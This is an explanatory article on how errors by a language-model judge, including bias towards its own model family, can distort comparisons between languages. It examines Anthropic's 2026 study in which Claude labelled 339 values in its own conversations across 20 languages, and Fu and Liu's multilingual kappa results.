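# Language bias when an AI model is judged by a model of its own family

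## How a judge's errors can hide or create a difference between languages

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write far more text than people can read and grade. Developers and researchers therefore often have a language model grade it, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge is the model that labels, scores or ranks the text, and the subject model is the one that wrote it. They often use a same-family judge, which comes from the same developer and model line as the subject model or is the subject model itself.

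Suppose a judge rates a chatbot from its own model family as warmer in Hindi than in English. The chatbot may really be warmer in Hindi, but the judge may also apply a looser standard to Hindi in general, or favor its own family more in Hindi than in English. The reported figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. This matters for Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), which relies on Claude to mark 339 values as present or absent in Claude's own conversations in 20 languages.

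### What a judge does, and why developers trust one

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave LLM-as-a-judge its name and described its main forms in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads a single answer and gives it a score or a label. Either form can include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise judging becomes harder to scale as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge is replaced.

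The main attraction of using a model as a judge is its low cost. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists the areas where model judges are now routinely used: benchmarks, the preference data that developers use in training, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and quality checks on live products. Fu and Liu (2025) point out in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* that annotators proficient in several languages are hard to find and expensive, which makes model judges even more attractive for multilingual work.

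Much of the trust in AI judges comes from a 2023 result. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers that six models gave to 80 questions. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, vote on the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that a good judge matches people "over 80%" of the time comes from this study.

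That figure leaves out ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which the researchers counted as ties. Excluding them left 859 of 1,343 votes on the first question of each conversation. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% among people. So GPT-4 was still about as good as another human voter, but neither was as reliable as "over 80%" suggests.

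The evidence was also in English, as the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) points out. The survey also shows how little work followed it up. Its search of the main archive of computational linguistics papers found 650 that mention model judges, but only 33 of those used them as evaluators in multilingual settings or in lower-resource languages, which have comparatively little text available for training models.

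*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human choice 68.8% of the time with ties included, only 2.8 percentage points more than a rule that always gives the most common label (66.0%). The judge was clearly better than the rule on a measure that gives rare labels equal weight (49.4 against 28.3), and newer models may well do better.

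### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, deals with this problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues give the agreement between two random judges as 50% when ties are excluded and 33% when they are included. Using those as the chance levels, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties gives a kappa of about 0.70, and its 66% with ties gives about 0.49. These values are rough because the standard calculation bases the chance level on how often each rater uses each label.

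A low kappa can result from one label dominating as well as from careless rating. If two raters each call 90% of answers "good" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% yields a kappa of only 0.17. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. All three of its trained human annotators gave the same rating in 81% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.28.

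Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Fu and Liu give one judge the same content in several languages and treat its verdicts in each language as a separate rater. A consistent judge would score near 1. But kappa doesn't measure whether the inconsistencies favour one language. A judge that makes scattered mistakes equally often in Hindi and English gets a low kappa, though it need not favour either language. If a judge instead gives matching verdicts on nearly everything but wrongly passes a few extra answers in Hindi, its kappa is high even though its errors create a false gap between the languages. Fu and Liu also note that a judge can be perfectly consistent by making the same mistake in every language.

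### The parts of a verdict

To see which errors matter for a comparison of languages, it helps to split a judge's average score for one model in one language into parts:

score = true behaviour − strictness + language bias + family preference + family-by-language interaction + noise

Strictness is how severely the judge grades in general, and it is the same for every model and language. Language bias is the judge's tendency to give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. Self-preference is its tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards other models in its family. The family term in the formula stands for whichever of these two applies. The interaction is how much stronger or weaker that preference is in a given language than on average.

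Psychometricians have long made part of this split with Rasch models, which estimate the quality of a piece of work and the severity of its raters together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human and model raters of summaries. In its model, the log-odds of a summary getting the next higher mark equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, a term for the criterion and a term for the step on the scale. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues also account for model family. They predict a judge's rating from a human rating of the same answer, the judge's general leniency, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for answers from other models in its family. They need the human rating because a model that gives its own answers high marks may have written better answers. Their equation has no term for language.

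Now compare one subject model in two languages, using one judge. Strictness is the same on both sides, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. So does family preference, since the subject model is equally related to the judge in both languages. What remains, apart from noise, is

reported gap = true gap + difference in language bias + difference in interaction

Suppose a model deserves 7 out of 10 in both Hindi and English. Its judge is too strict by 1 point but adds 0.5 points for models of its own family, so it reports 6.5 in both languages. The scores are wrong, but they correctly show no gap between the languages. If the bonus is instead 0.8 in Hindi and 0.2 in English, the judge reports 6.8 and 6.2, which is a false gap of 0.6. Evidence that a judge favours its family is therefore not enough to discredit its comparison of languages, because the favour would also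 have to vary by language.

When models are compared within a single language, language bias cancels out but family preference remains. Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in 2023 and found that, relative to human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the effect was real. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured their own family in nine of twelve related pairs of judge and writer. The effects varied across languages, which is evidence that family preference and language interact.

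One possible source of such an interaction is familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the successive words. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that judges' preference for their own writing may be part of a wider preference for low-perplexity text. A text's familiarity could depend on both its author and its language. It is hard to predict whether writing by a model from the judge's family would stand out more in English or in Yoruba.

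Even when accurate human scores show the true gap between languages, a study with one judge and one subject model can recover only the sum of two errors, the judge's language bias and the interaction between language and its bias toward its own family. To separate them, researchers need the same judge to score an unrelated model's text in the same languages. Language bias affects both models' scores, so subtracting the unrelated model's error from the related model's leaves the interaction.

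The cancellation also assumes that bonuses simply add up, which they can't fully do near the top of a scale. In *Play Favorites*, the judges' average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. If a model's English answers already get nearly full marks, a family bonus can raise mainly its scores in weaker languages. The reported gap between languages then shrinks even though the underlying preference is the same in all of them, so the reported scores also show an interaction between family and language.

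### When the judge only marks a trait as present or absent

For yes-or-no labels the errors take a different form. Two numbers describe them, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define both against human judgment. Applied to warmth, sensitivity is the share of truly warm conversations that the judge marks as warm, and specificity is the share of conversations without warmth that it marks as lacking it. A stricter judge, in the sense of *Rating the Raters* (2026), is less likely to mark a feature as present, so it has lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The rate that the judge reports is

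observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the warm conversations that the judge correctly labels as warm, and the second counts the others that it wrongly labels as warm. In using the word "true", Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. That is a strong assumption for a quality like warmth across languages with different customs of politeness.

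If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two languages, the false alarms partly cancel and the formula reduces to

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses to summarize judge quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so equal errors shrink a gap and can never enlarge it. They could reverse it only if J were negative, meaning the judge did worse than guessing.

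Unequal errors have no such limit. The table uses invented numbers for a judge whose sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity 0.9 in English throughout.

| Hindi sensitivity / specificity | True warmth, Hindi / English | Reported warmth, Hindi / English | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 60% / 40% | 52% / 38% | Shrinks from 20 points to 14 |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 38% | Grows to 22 points |
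| 0.55 / 0.9 | 60% / 40% | 37% / 38% | Vanishes, and slightly reverses |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 40% / 40% | 50% / 38% | A gap of 12 points appears from nothing |

In the second row, the judge's figure for Hindi is exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out, at 12% of all conversations each. In the last row, Hindi is no warmer than English, but the same error rates make it appear to differ.

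False alarms especially distort the measured rates of rare traits, because nearly every conversation lacks the trait and could be wrongly flagged. In another invented example, a value appears in 2% of conversations in both languages, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 in both. If its specificity is 0.99 in one language and 0.97 in the other, it will flag the value in 2.6% of conversations in the first and 4.5% in the second. A study that labels hundreds of values will probably include many rare ones, and a small spot check would not catch a two-point difference in specificity.

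### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Such reversals occur in practice. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and another, Gemma 4 31B, scored it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. Gemma 4 belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, so a same-family judge can distort a comparison without favouring its own family. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to languages.

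A judge that is accurate on average may still be unreliable for comparing conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using six kinds of prompt, and detected unsupported claims with an automatic scorer. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but with 48 responses per prompt, Crayton could not rule out chance. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched sets of responses. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the labels of a second rater, another language model, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The choice of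 scorer therefore changed the result, though the comparison does not show which scorer was right. Applied to languages, this implies that a judge's accuracy in English, or averaged over twenty languages, does not validate a difference between any two of them.

Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

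But these corrections need the judge's error rates for each language. If the rates are measured only in English and applied to the last row of the table, where the true gap is zero, the correction properly moves English from 38% to 40% but moves Hindi from 50% to 57%. The false gap grows from 12 points to 17. Fiedler found the same problem in real data. When the two models shared one set of error rates, the correction moved the estimate from Mistral Large from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33.

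Measuring the rates separately for each language takes a lot of human labelling. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 that reports a rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-labelled examples are needed to get an uncertainty interval less than ten percentage points wide, however many verdicts the judge supplies. Twenty languages would therefore need about 4,000 human labels for a single trait, and the interval for the difference between two languages would still be wider than the interval for either one.

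## Claude's values in 20 languages, labelled by Claude

Anthropic's study of 13 July 2026 compares 20 languages on 339 values. Anthropic had Claude make all of the roughly 105 million yes-or-no decisions behind the study. A full check of Claude as judge would take more than 1.3 million human labels, assuming 200 for each value in each language, as in Lee and colleagues' example. Anthropic tested the method on far smaller samples, and the reliability of the language findings depends largely on those tests.

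### From conversations to four axes

The study covers conversations in which someone asked Claude for something with no single right answer, such as advice on whether to take a new job. A value here is any consideration about what is good or important that shapes the reply, such as honesty or encouragement. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic as saying that the word means "values reflected by Claude's behaviour and outputs" and does not imply that Claude holds values of its own.

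The list of values came from the company's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 308,210 subjective conversations from one week in February 2025 and named each value in the AI's replies in one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct values. For the 2026 study, researchers manually merged values with similar meanings, leaving 339.

They then drew 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample is split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the service's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The equal split matters because the models differ in character and in who uses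 them. Sonnet 4.6 is the default free model, as The Week notes, while Opus 4.7 is paid. If Sonnet 4.6 were the warmest model and Hindi speakers mostly used it, Claude would look warmer in Hindi in a random sample for that reason alone.

Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and the researchers adjusted statistically for all three. Without that adjustment, Claude would look warmer in a language whose speakers often ask for birthday greetings than in one whose speakers ask for business advice.

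Finally, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together or to displace each other, and placed them along a few common lines. Replies that Claude had marked as warm, for example, often also carried the labels "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". That pattern became a line from warmth to rigor, and each conversation has a position on it. There are four such axes:

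- Deference vs. Caution runs from accommodation, adaptability and respect for preferences to responsible guidance and harm reduction.
- Warmth vs. Rigor runs from positive framing and encouragement to accuracy and transparency.
- Depth vs. Brevity runs from nuance and critical thinking to brevity and compliance.
- Candor vs. Execution runs from intellectual honesty and humility to results orientation and optimization.

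Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder, this figure applies to the variation left after adjusting for task, topic and user values. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four dimensions would capture only about 1.2%. But the axes still miss most of the variation, so two languages could differ on many individual values without differing much on the axes.

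A language's position on an axis is also relative. Hindi conversations can sit towards the warm end because Claude marked more warmth in them or because it marked less rigor. Two of the axes pair values that are not opposites. According to The Decoder, more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. Conversations in a language that leans towards execution may therefore be no less candid than those in other languages.

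### The differences between models and between languages

The table shows the leans Anthropic highlights for each model and the languages it names at either end of each axis. The numbers are in standard deviations (σ), which measure how widely individual conversations spread around their average.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Languages at either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
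| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigor | rigor | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigor) |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
| Candor vs. Execution | – | execution | candor | Dutch (candor), Indonesian (execution) |

Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations. The largest difference, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, is 0.38σ. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For warmth, the 0.27σ difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 corresponds to about 58%.

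The figures do not quite fit the description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor. Three equal groups must average to zero, so if Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17σ towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is 0.10σ towards rigor, Opus 4.7 should be about 0.07σ towards rigor, slightly less than Opus 4.6.

Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic. In both languages, the study associates this with polite language, humor, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. On all four axes, Claude leaned one way in English (caution, rigor, depth and candor) and the opposite way in Arabic (deference, warmth, brevity and execution).

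Languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution, and least on Deference vs. Caution and Depth vs. Brevity. Among the gaps between models whose sizes were published, the largest are on those last two axes. The differences between languages therefore probably have a different cause from the differences between models. Training data or conversational custom could explain the language differences, but so could the judge, whose standards for warmth may well vary more by language than its standards for depth.

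Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between languages, because with about 15,500 conversations per language, the typical random error in a language's average is below 0.01σ. But a large sample doesn't reduce systematic errors. If Claude is slightly too ready to mark warmth in Hindi, labelling more Hindi conversations would not correct the bias.

In the study's best-known example, Anthropic imagines two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. This illustrates what the averages might mean in practice, but nobody in the study sent Claude the same plan in both languages. The conversations came from different people with different requests, and the statistical adjustments can make them comparable only as far as Claude described them correctly. The Week went further and suggested that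 readers who want a friendlier tone might switch their language settings.

### Where Claude judges Claude

According to The Decoder, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models in the study. It had therefore written a third of the conversations in each language, and two closely related models had written the rest. The overlap was greater in the 2025 study, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the values and had also written 91% of the conversations in the original sample.

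Self-preference is hard to define for labels like these, because neither warmth nor rigor is the better mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour, since its training emphasized helpfulness. Helpfulness was the most common value they found, in 23.4% of conversations, though that could be because Claude is usually helpful. They also make the opposite case, that Claude may understand the principles behind its own replies better than another model would. Sonnet 4.6 might also treat its own style as normal and overlook some of its warmth, in which case the study would understate how warm it is.

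Such tendencies matter for the comparison of languages if they vary between them. For example, Sonnet 4.6 might recognize its own habits of encouragement more reliably in English than in Indonesian. Every conversation in the sample came from a Claude model, so the data cannot be used to separate this effect from language bias.

Another problem is that the 339 values descend from short English keywords, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may underrepresent perspectives from other cultures. If a form of respect familiar to Arabic speakers has no neat English name, it has to go under the nearest label, perhaps "accommodation" or "respect for preferences". Both labels weigh heavily towards deference on one axis and brevity on another. If Claude used them too freely in Arabic, it would push the Arabic results towards deference and brevity, the same directions the study reports.

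Missed values could have a similar effect. Nuance, critical thinking and intellectual humility take close reading to detect, and Claude may read most closely in English. If it overlooked these values more often in other languages, like the judge with unequal sensitivity in the earlier example, its English responses would look deeper and more candid than they are. This is only a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the direction of the study's findings for English on those axes. The result for warmth is also somewhat suspect, because separate experiments have found that judges score identical answers generously in Hindi and Arabic.

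The descriptions of behaviour, including phrases such as "humor and playfulness", came from the same Claude-based tool that labelled the values, so they aren't independent evidence that the labels are right. Whenever the tool marked a value as present, it also wrote a short account of how Claude had expressed it, and the researchers grouped and summarized those accounts. If the tool labelled ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, its account would probably contain the same mistake.

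### Errors in the controls

Claude also labelled the task, topic and user values. The user-value labels matter a great deal for warmth because Claude often mirrors the person it is talking to. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in about a fifth of the supportive conversations in which the user expressed one. If Hindi speakers write more warmly, some of Claude's warmth in Hindi is a response to them, and the adjustment is supposed to remove that part.

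Adjusting for users' warmth can isolate the effect of language only if the judge notices that warmth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude replies warmly to 60% of warm users and 30% of other users, in both Hindi and English. If half of the Hindi speakers are warm but only a fifth of the English speakers are, Claude's overall rate is 45% in Hindi and 36% in English. A perfect adjustment would remove this gap, because the language itself makes no difference.

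Suppose the judge labels Claude's replies perfectly but recognizes only half of the warm users in each language. Many of the users it marks as "not warm" are then actually warm, and Hindi has more of them than English. Claude is warm in 40% of the Hindi conversations with that mark and 33% of the English ones. A false gap of seven points remains after the adjustment, even though the judge is equally accurate in both languages.

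When the judge's errors in labelling Claude's own behaviour are equal across languages, they can only shrink a gap between languages. Equal errors in the controls, however, can leave a false gap after adjustment. Errors can also offset each other. If the judge overestimates the warmth of everything written in Hindi, including users' messages, the adjustment will remove some of the excess from Claude's measured warmth.

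The 2025 study gives a rough idea of how good the user labels are. Human reviewers accepted 93.8% of Claude's outputs for user values and 98.8% for the AI's values. To protect privacy, Claude was prompted to count only values that users stated directly. If the 2026 prompt kept that rule, Claude would miss much of the courtesy in languages such as Hindi, where speakers convey respect through their choice of pronoun and verb form.

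The selection of conversations raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In 2025 Claude 3.5 Haiku classified conversations as subjective or not, and reviewers agreed with it in 97.8% of 90 cases. For the 2026 study, Anthropic again used its Claude-based tool to draw the sample. If such a filter admits more factual requests in one language than in another, the two samples differ before the values are labelled.

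### What 98.8% agreement means

Huang and colleagues' figure of 98.8% is the strongest published evidence that Claude can label its own values. Six reviewers read 80 conversations along with Claude's labels and reasoning. The percentage corresponds to 79 acceptable outputs out of 80. With so few cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 7%.

Checking whether Claude's labels are correct reveals little about the values it missed. Suppose a reply expresses ten values and Claude lists four of them. A reviewer who checks only that list will find no errors. Precision, the share of labels that are correct, is therefore 100%, even though sensitivity, the share of expressed values that Claude listed, is only 40%.

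The reviewers were instructed to think of the values they would have named themselves, check that Claude's list covered them well, and check that its reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation. A glaring omission would probably have counted against Claude. But the reviewers could see Claude's answer, which may have influenced the values they thought of, and "good coverage" is a lenient standard. The study did not measure how often Claude found a value that people had identified independently.

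The paper also did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with each other, which it lists as a limitation. The reviewers reported difficulty telling ordinary helpfulness and enthusiasm from something exceptional, and deciding whose values a text expresses. For example, when Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, it is debatable whether the "religious devotion" is Claude's. Both problems could vary by language, since Hindi and English speakers differ in what they consider ordinary politeness and in the kinds of text they ask for.

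Huang and colleagues do not state which languages the 80 conversations were in or which languages the reviewers could read. They say only that their analysis as a whole was not limited to English. Even if the 80 had been spread evenly over 20 languages, each language would have had four conversations, too few to compare error rates. To protect privacy, the researchers reviewed only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, so the sample was also not random.

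The result doesn't carry over directly to the 2026 study. In 2025 an older model listed the values it found, on average four per conversation. In 2026 a newer model had to make a decision about each of 339 values for every conversation. Checking 80 conversations that thoroughly would take more than 27,000 decisions, and no reviewer can keep 339 possibilities in mind while reading. Sonnet 4.6 may well be the better judge, but the earlier percentage isn't evidence of that.

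### Manual review and translated conversations

The Decoder reports two checks on the labelling in the 2026 study, a manual review and a test with 800 conversations translated into eight languages.

A manual review can catch labels that plainly don't fit, and it adds judgment from outside the Claude family. But to assess language bias, it needs reviewers fluent in each language and enough conversations per language to compare error rates. Ideally, the reviewers would also label the text before seeing Claude's answer.

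The translation test measures the effect of language on Claude's labels much more directly. If Claude marks a conversation as warm in a Hindi translation but not in the English original, the difference cannot come from the user's topic or the content of Claude's replies. Each conversation serves as its own control, so the test needs no adjustments for task and user values. A large and consistent shift towards warmth in the Hindi versions would be a serious reason to doubt the main result.

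A shift in the labels would still need interpretation, because translation only roughly preserves content. English has one everyday word for "you", while Hindi has three with different degrees of respect and intimacy, so a translator must add information that the original lacks. A polite choice might make the text warmer, and the judge would then be right to label it differently. Translation can also hide bias. If a stiff translation loses some of the original's warmth and the judge overrates warmth in that language, the two effects may cancel out and leave the labels unchanged.

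Translated text also differs from what Claude writes when someone writes to it in Hindi. Its Hindi replies may contain polite set phrases and idioms that no translation from English would produce. If those are the features the judge misreads, the test will miss the problem.

The phrase "800 conversations translated into eight languages" could mean 800 per language or 100, which affects how small a shift the test could detect. If the judge's label for a given value changed purely at random in 10% of pairs, a net shift would have to be about two percentage points to be distinguishable from chance with 800 pairs, and about six with 100. For a value that occurs in 2% of conversations, 100 pairs would contain only about two examples. At least eleven of the twenty languages also had no direct test.

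The most important limitation for the question of family bias is that Claude is still the judge when the language changes. If Claude reads a translated conversation the same way as the original, that is evidence against a general language bias, but it doesn't show how a judge from another company would have labelled either version. If the translation removed the familiar style of Claude's writing, it may also have removed what triggers a family preference. The test could then find no bias even though the preference was present in the real conversations.

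Huang and colleagues used Claude as the judge for reasons of scale and privacy, and sending users' conversations to a competitor's model would be hard to reconcile with protecting their privacy. But Claude could instead label another company's chatbot, as the 2025 paper does on a small scale. To show what their prompts produce, the researchers ran them on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs in many languages. In one, a user demanded proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and ChatGPT repeatedly referred the question to scholars. Claude's labels were "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise".

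A larger version of that exercise, with enough conversations in each language, would supply the unrelated model that the 2026 study lacks.

### The match with people's impressions

Anthropic also argues that the labels measure something real because the results agree with what people say about the models. Users have said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff describe it as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and the company called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch post.

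This match is reasonable evidence for the comparison of models. If Sonnet 4.6 had come out as the coldest of the three, something would probably have been wrong with the labels. The match also makes it less likely that Sonnet 4.6 looks warm only because it was judging itself. The Decoder objects that the match is not an independent check, because the profiles largely agree with Anthropic's own earlier descriptions. The users' comments are more independent, but people who have read that a model is warm may be quicker to notice its warmth.

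The match offers almost no support for the comparison of languages. Each model's average draws equally on the same 20 languages, so language bias largely cancels out when models are compared. The method could therefore describe the models correctly and still be wrong about Hindi. A comparable check for languages would need impressions from people who regularly use Claude in two languages about whether it is warmer in one of them, and the study cites none.

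### What Anthropic leaves open

According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not rule out that some language bias remains in the labels. If the differences are real, the company is unsure what causes them. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. The kind of data may also matter, since a language whose texts are largely professional writing could teach Claude different values from one with more casual text. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either.

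Anthropic is also undecided about whether the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, and a uniform level of warmth could seem cold to some users and effusive to others. Or Claude may match its intended behaviour less closely in some languages and serve their speakers less well. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, lists warmth, caution and honesty as core values but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic says that deciding this would require weighing the views of each language's speakers. The company has not yet measured how the differences affect users' trust, wellbeing or decisions.

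Anthropic also proposes using the axes to monitor new models and to test whether changes in training shift Claude's values as intended. The judge's errors could then affect how Claude is trained. Suppose Claude is equally warm in Hindi and English, but the judge rates it warmer in Hindi. Developers who trained away the apparent difference would make Claude colder to Hindi speakers, and the same judge would then rate the two languages as equal.

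## Correct answers judged in 25 languages

Anthropic's translation test compared Claude's labels for the same conversations in different languages. Fu and Liu had already tried something similar in more languages. They gave five judges correct answers in 25 languages and reported an average kappa of about 0.3, a figure later studies often repeat. The judges were inconsistent, but kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every verdict should be the same, and it can be lower for a more consistent judge than for a less consistent one.

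### Five judges and five parallel datasets

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, and Aya Expanse 32B, which Cohere trained for multilingual use. All are now old. Each of the five datasets has the same content in several languages, but none covers all 25. XQuAD has 1,191 questions about short passages in 11 languages, and XDailyDialog has 996 conversations in four. The others are MGSM (250 mathematics problems), WMT23 (196 translations) and WikiLingua (142 summaries).

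The judges assessed the reference answers, which the datasets supply as correct. Fu and Liu chose these because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain. The instructions were in English and named the language of the text. The judge gave a short reason, then either a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" or a grade from 1 to 5. A perfect judge would mark every answer "correct" or grade it 5.

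In the yes-or-no test, kappa ranged from 0.07 (Llama on XQuAD) to 0.54 (GPT-4o on WikiLingua). GPT-4o had the highest average, at 0.34, and Llama the lowest, at 0.16. The 25 pairings of judge and dataset average 0.24 in this test and 0.17 for grades, so "about 0.3" is if anything too high. Grades leave more room for disagreement, and Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5.

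Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English ones best. On XQuAD, for example, the kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German. Agreement was weaker for languages such as Arabic and Telugu. The lowest agreement in the paper is 0.002, for Telugu on MGSM. The text attributes it to Llama, but the comparison by language covers only GPT-4o, Qwen and Aya, so it is unclear which judge produced it.

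The effect of language is also hard to separate from the effect of task, because Telugu, Swahili and Bengali appear only in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, and the judges were inconsistent on mathematics in most languages. It is also unclear whether a shortage of training text explains the result for Arabic. Fu and Liu call Arabic low-resource, but their later study with a colleague uses a classification that puts it in the high-resource group.

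Neither multilingual training nor larger size reliably raised kappa. Aya averaged 0.27 in the yes-or-no test, the same as Qwen, and its grades on MGSM had a kappa of only 0.03. Among versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), consistency didn't rise or fall steadily with size, and the 14-billion version did better than the largest one on WMT23. The largest Aya model did better than the smaller Aya models, though only slightly on WMT23.

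### When nearly every verdict is the same

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers on XQuAD, yet its kappa was only 0.14. The formula for Fleiss' kappa explains how both can be true. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025) set out in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, it estimates chance agreement by squaring the share of verdicts in each category and adding the results. Since every answer was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy is also its share of "correct" verdicts:

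chance agreement = 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.9545

raw agreement = 0.9545 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.9545) = 0.961

For a random XQuAD answer and a random pair of languages, GPT-3.5 gives the same verdict in both languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o accepted only 65.57% of the WikiLingua summaries, so its chance agreement is 54.85%, and its kappa of 0.54 implies a raw agreement of about 79%. That kappa is the highest in the study, even though GPT-4o changed its verdict between languages on WikiLingua about five times as often as GPT-3.5 did on XQuAD.

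The same calculation gives the raw agreement for the other judges:

| Judge | XQuAD: accuracy | Kappa | Raw agreement | WikiLingua: accuracy | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% | 56.1% | 0.17 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% | 67.7% | 0.35 | 72% |
| Aya Expanse | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% | 89.9% | 0.34 | 88% |
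| Llama 3.3 | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% | 59.8% | 0.23 | 63% |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* examines, it becomes evident once one category makes up more than about 60% of the ratings. In Fu and Liu's yes-or-no test, 21 of the 25 pairings exceed that share.

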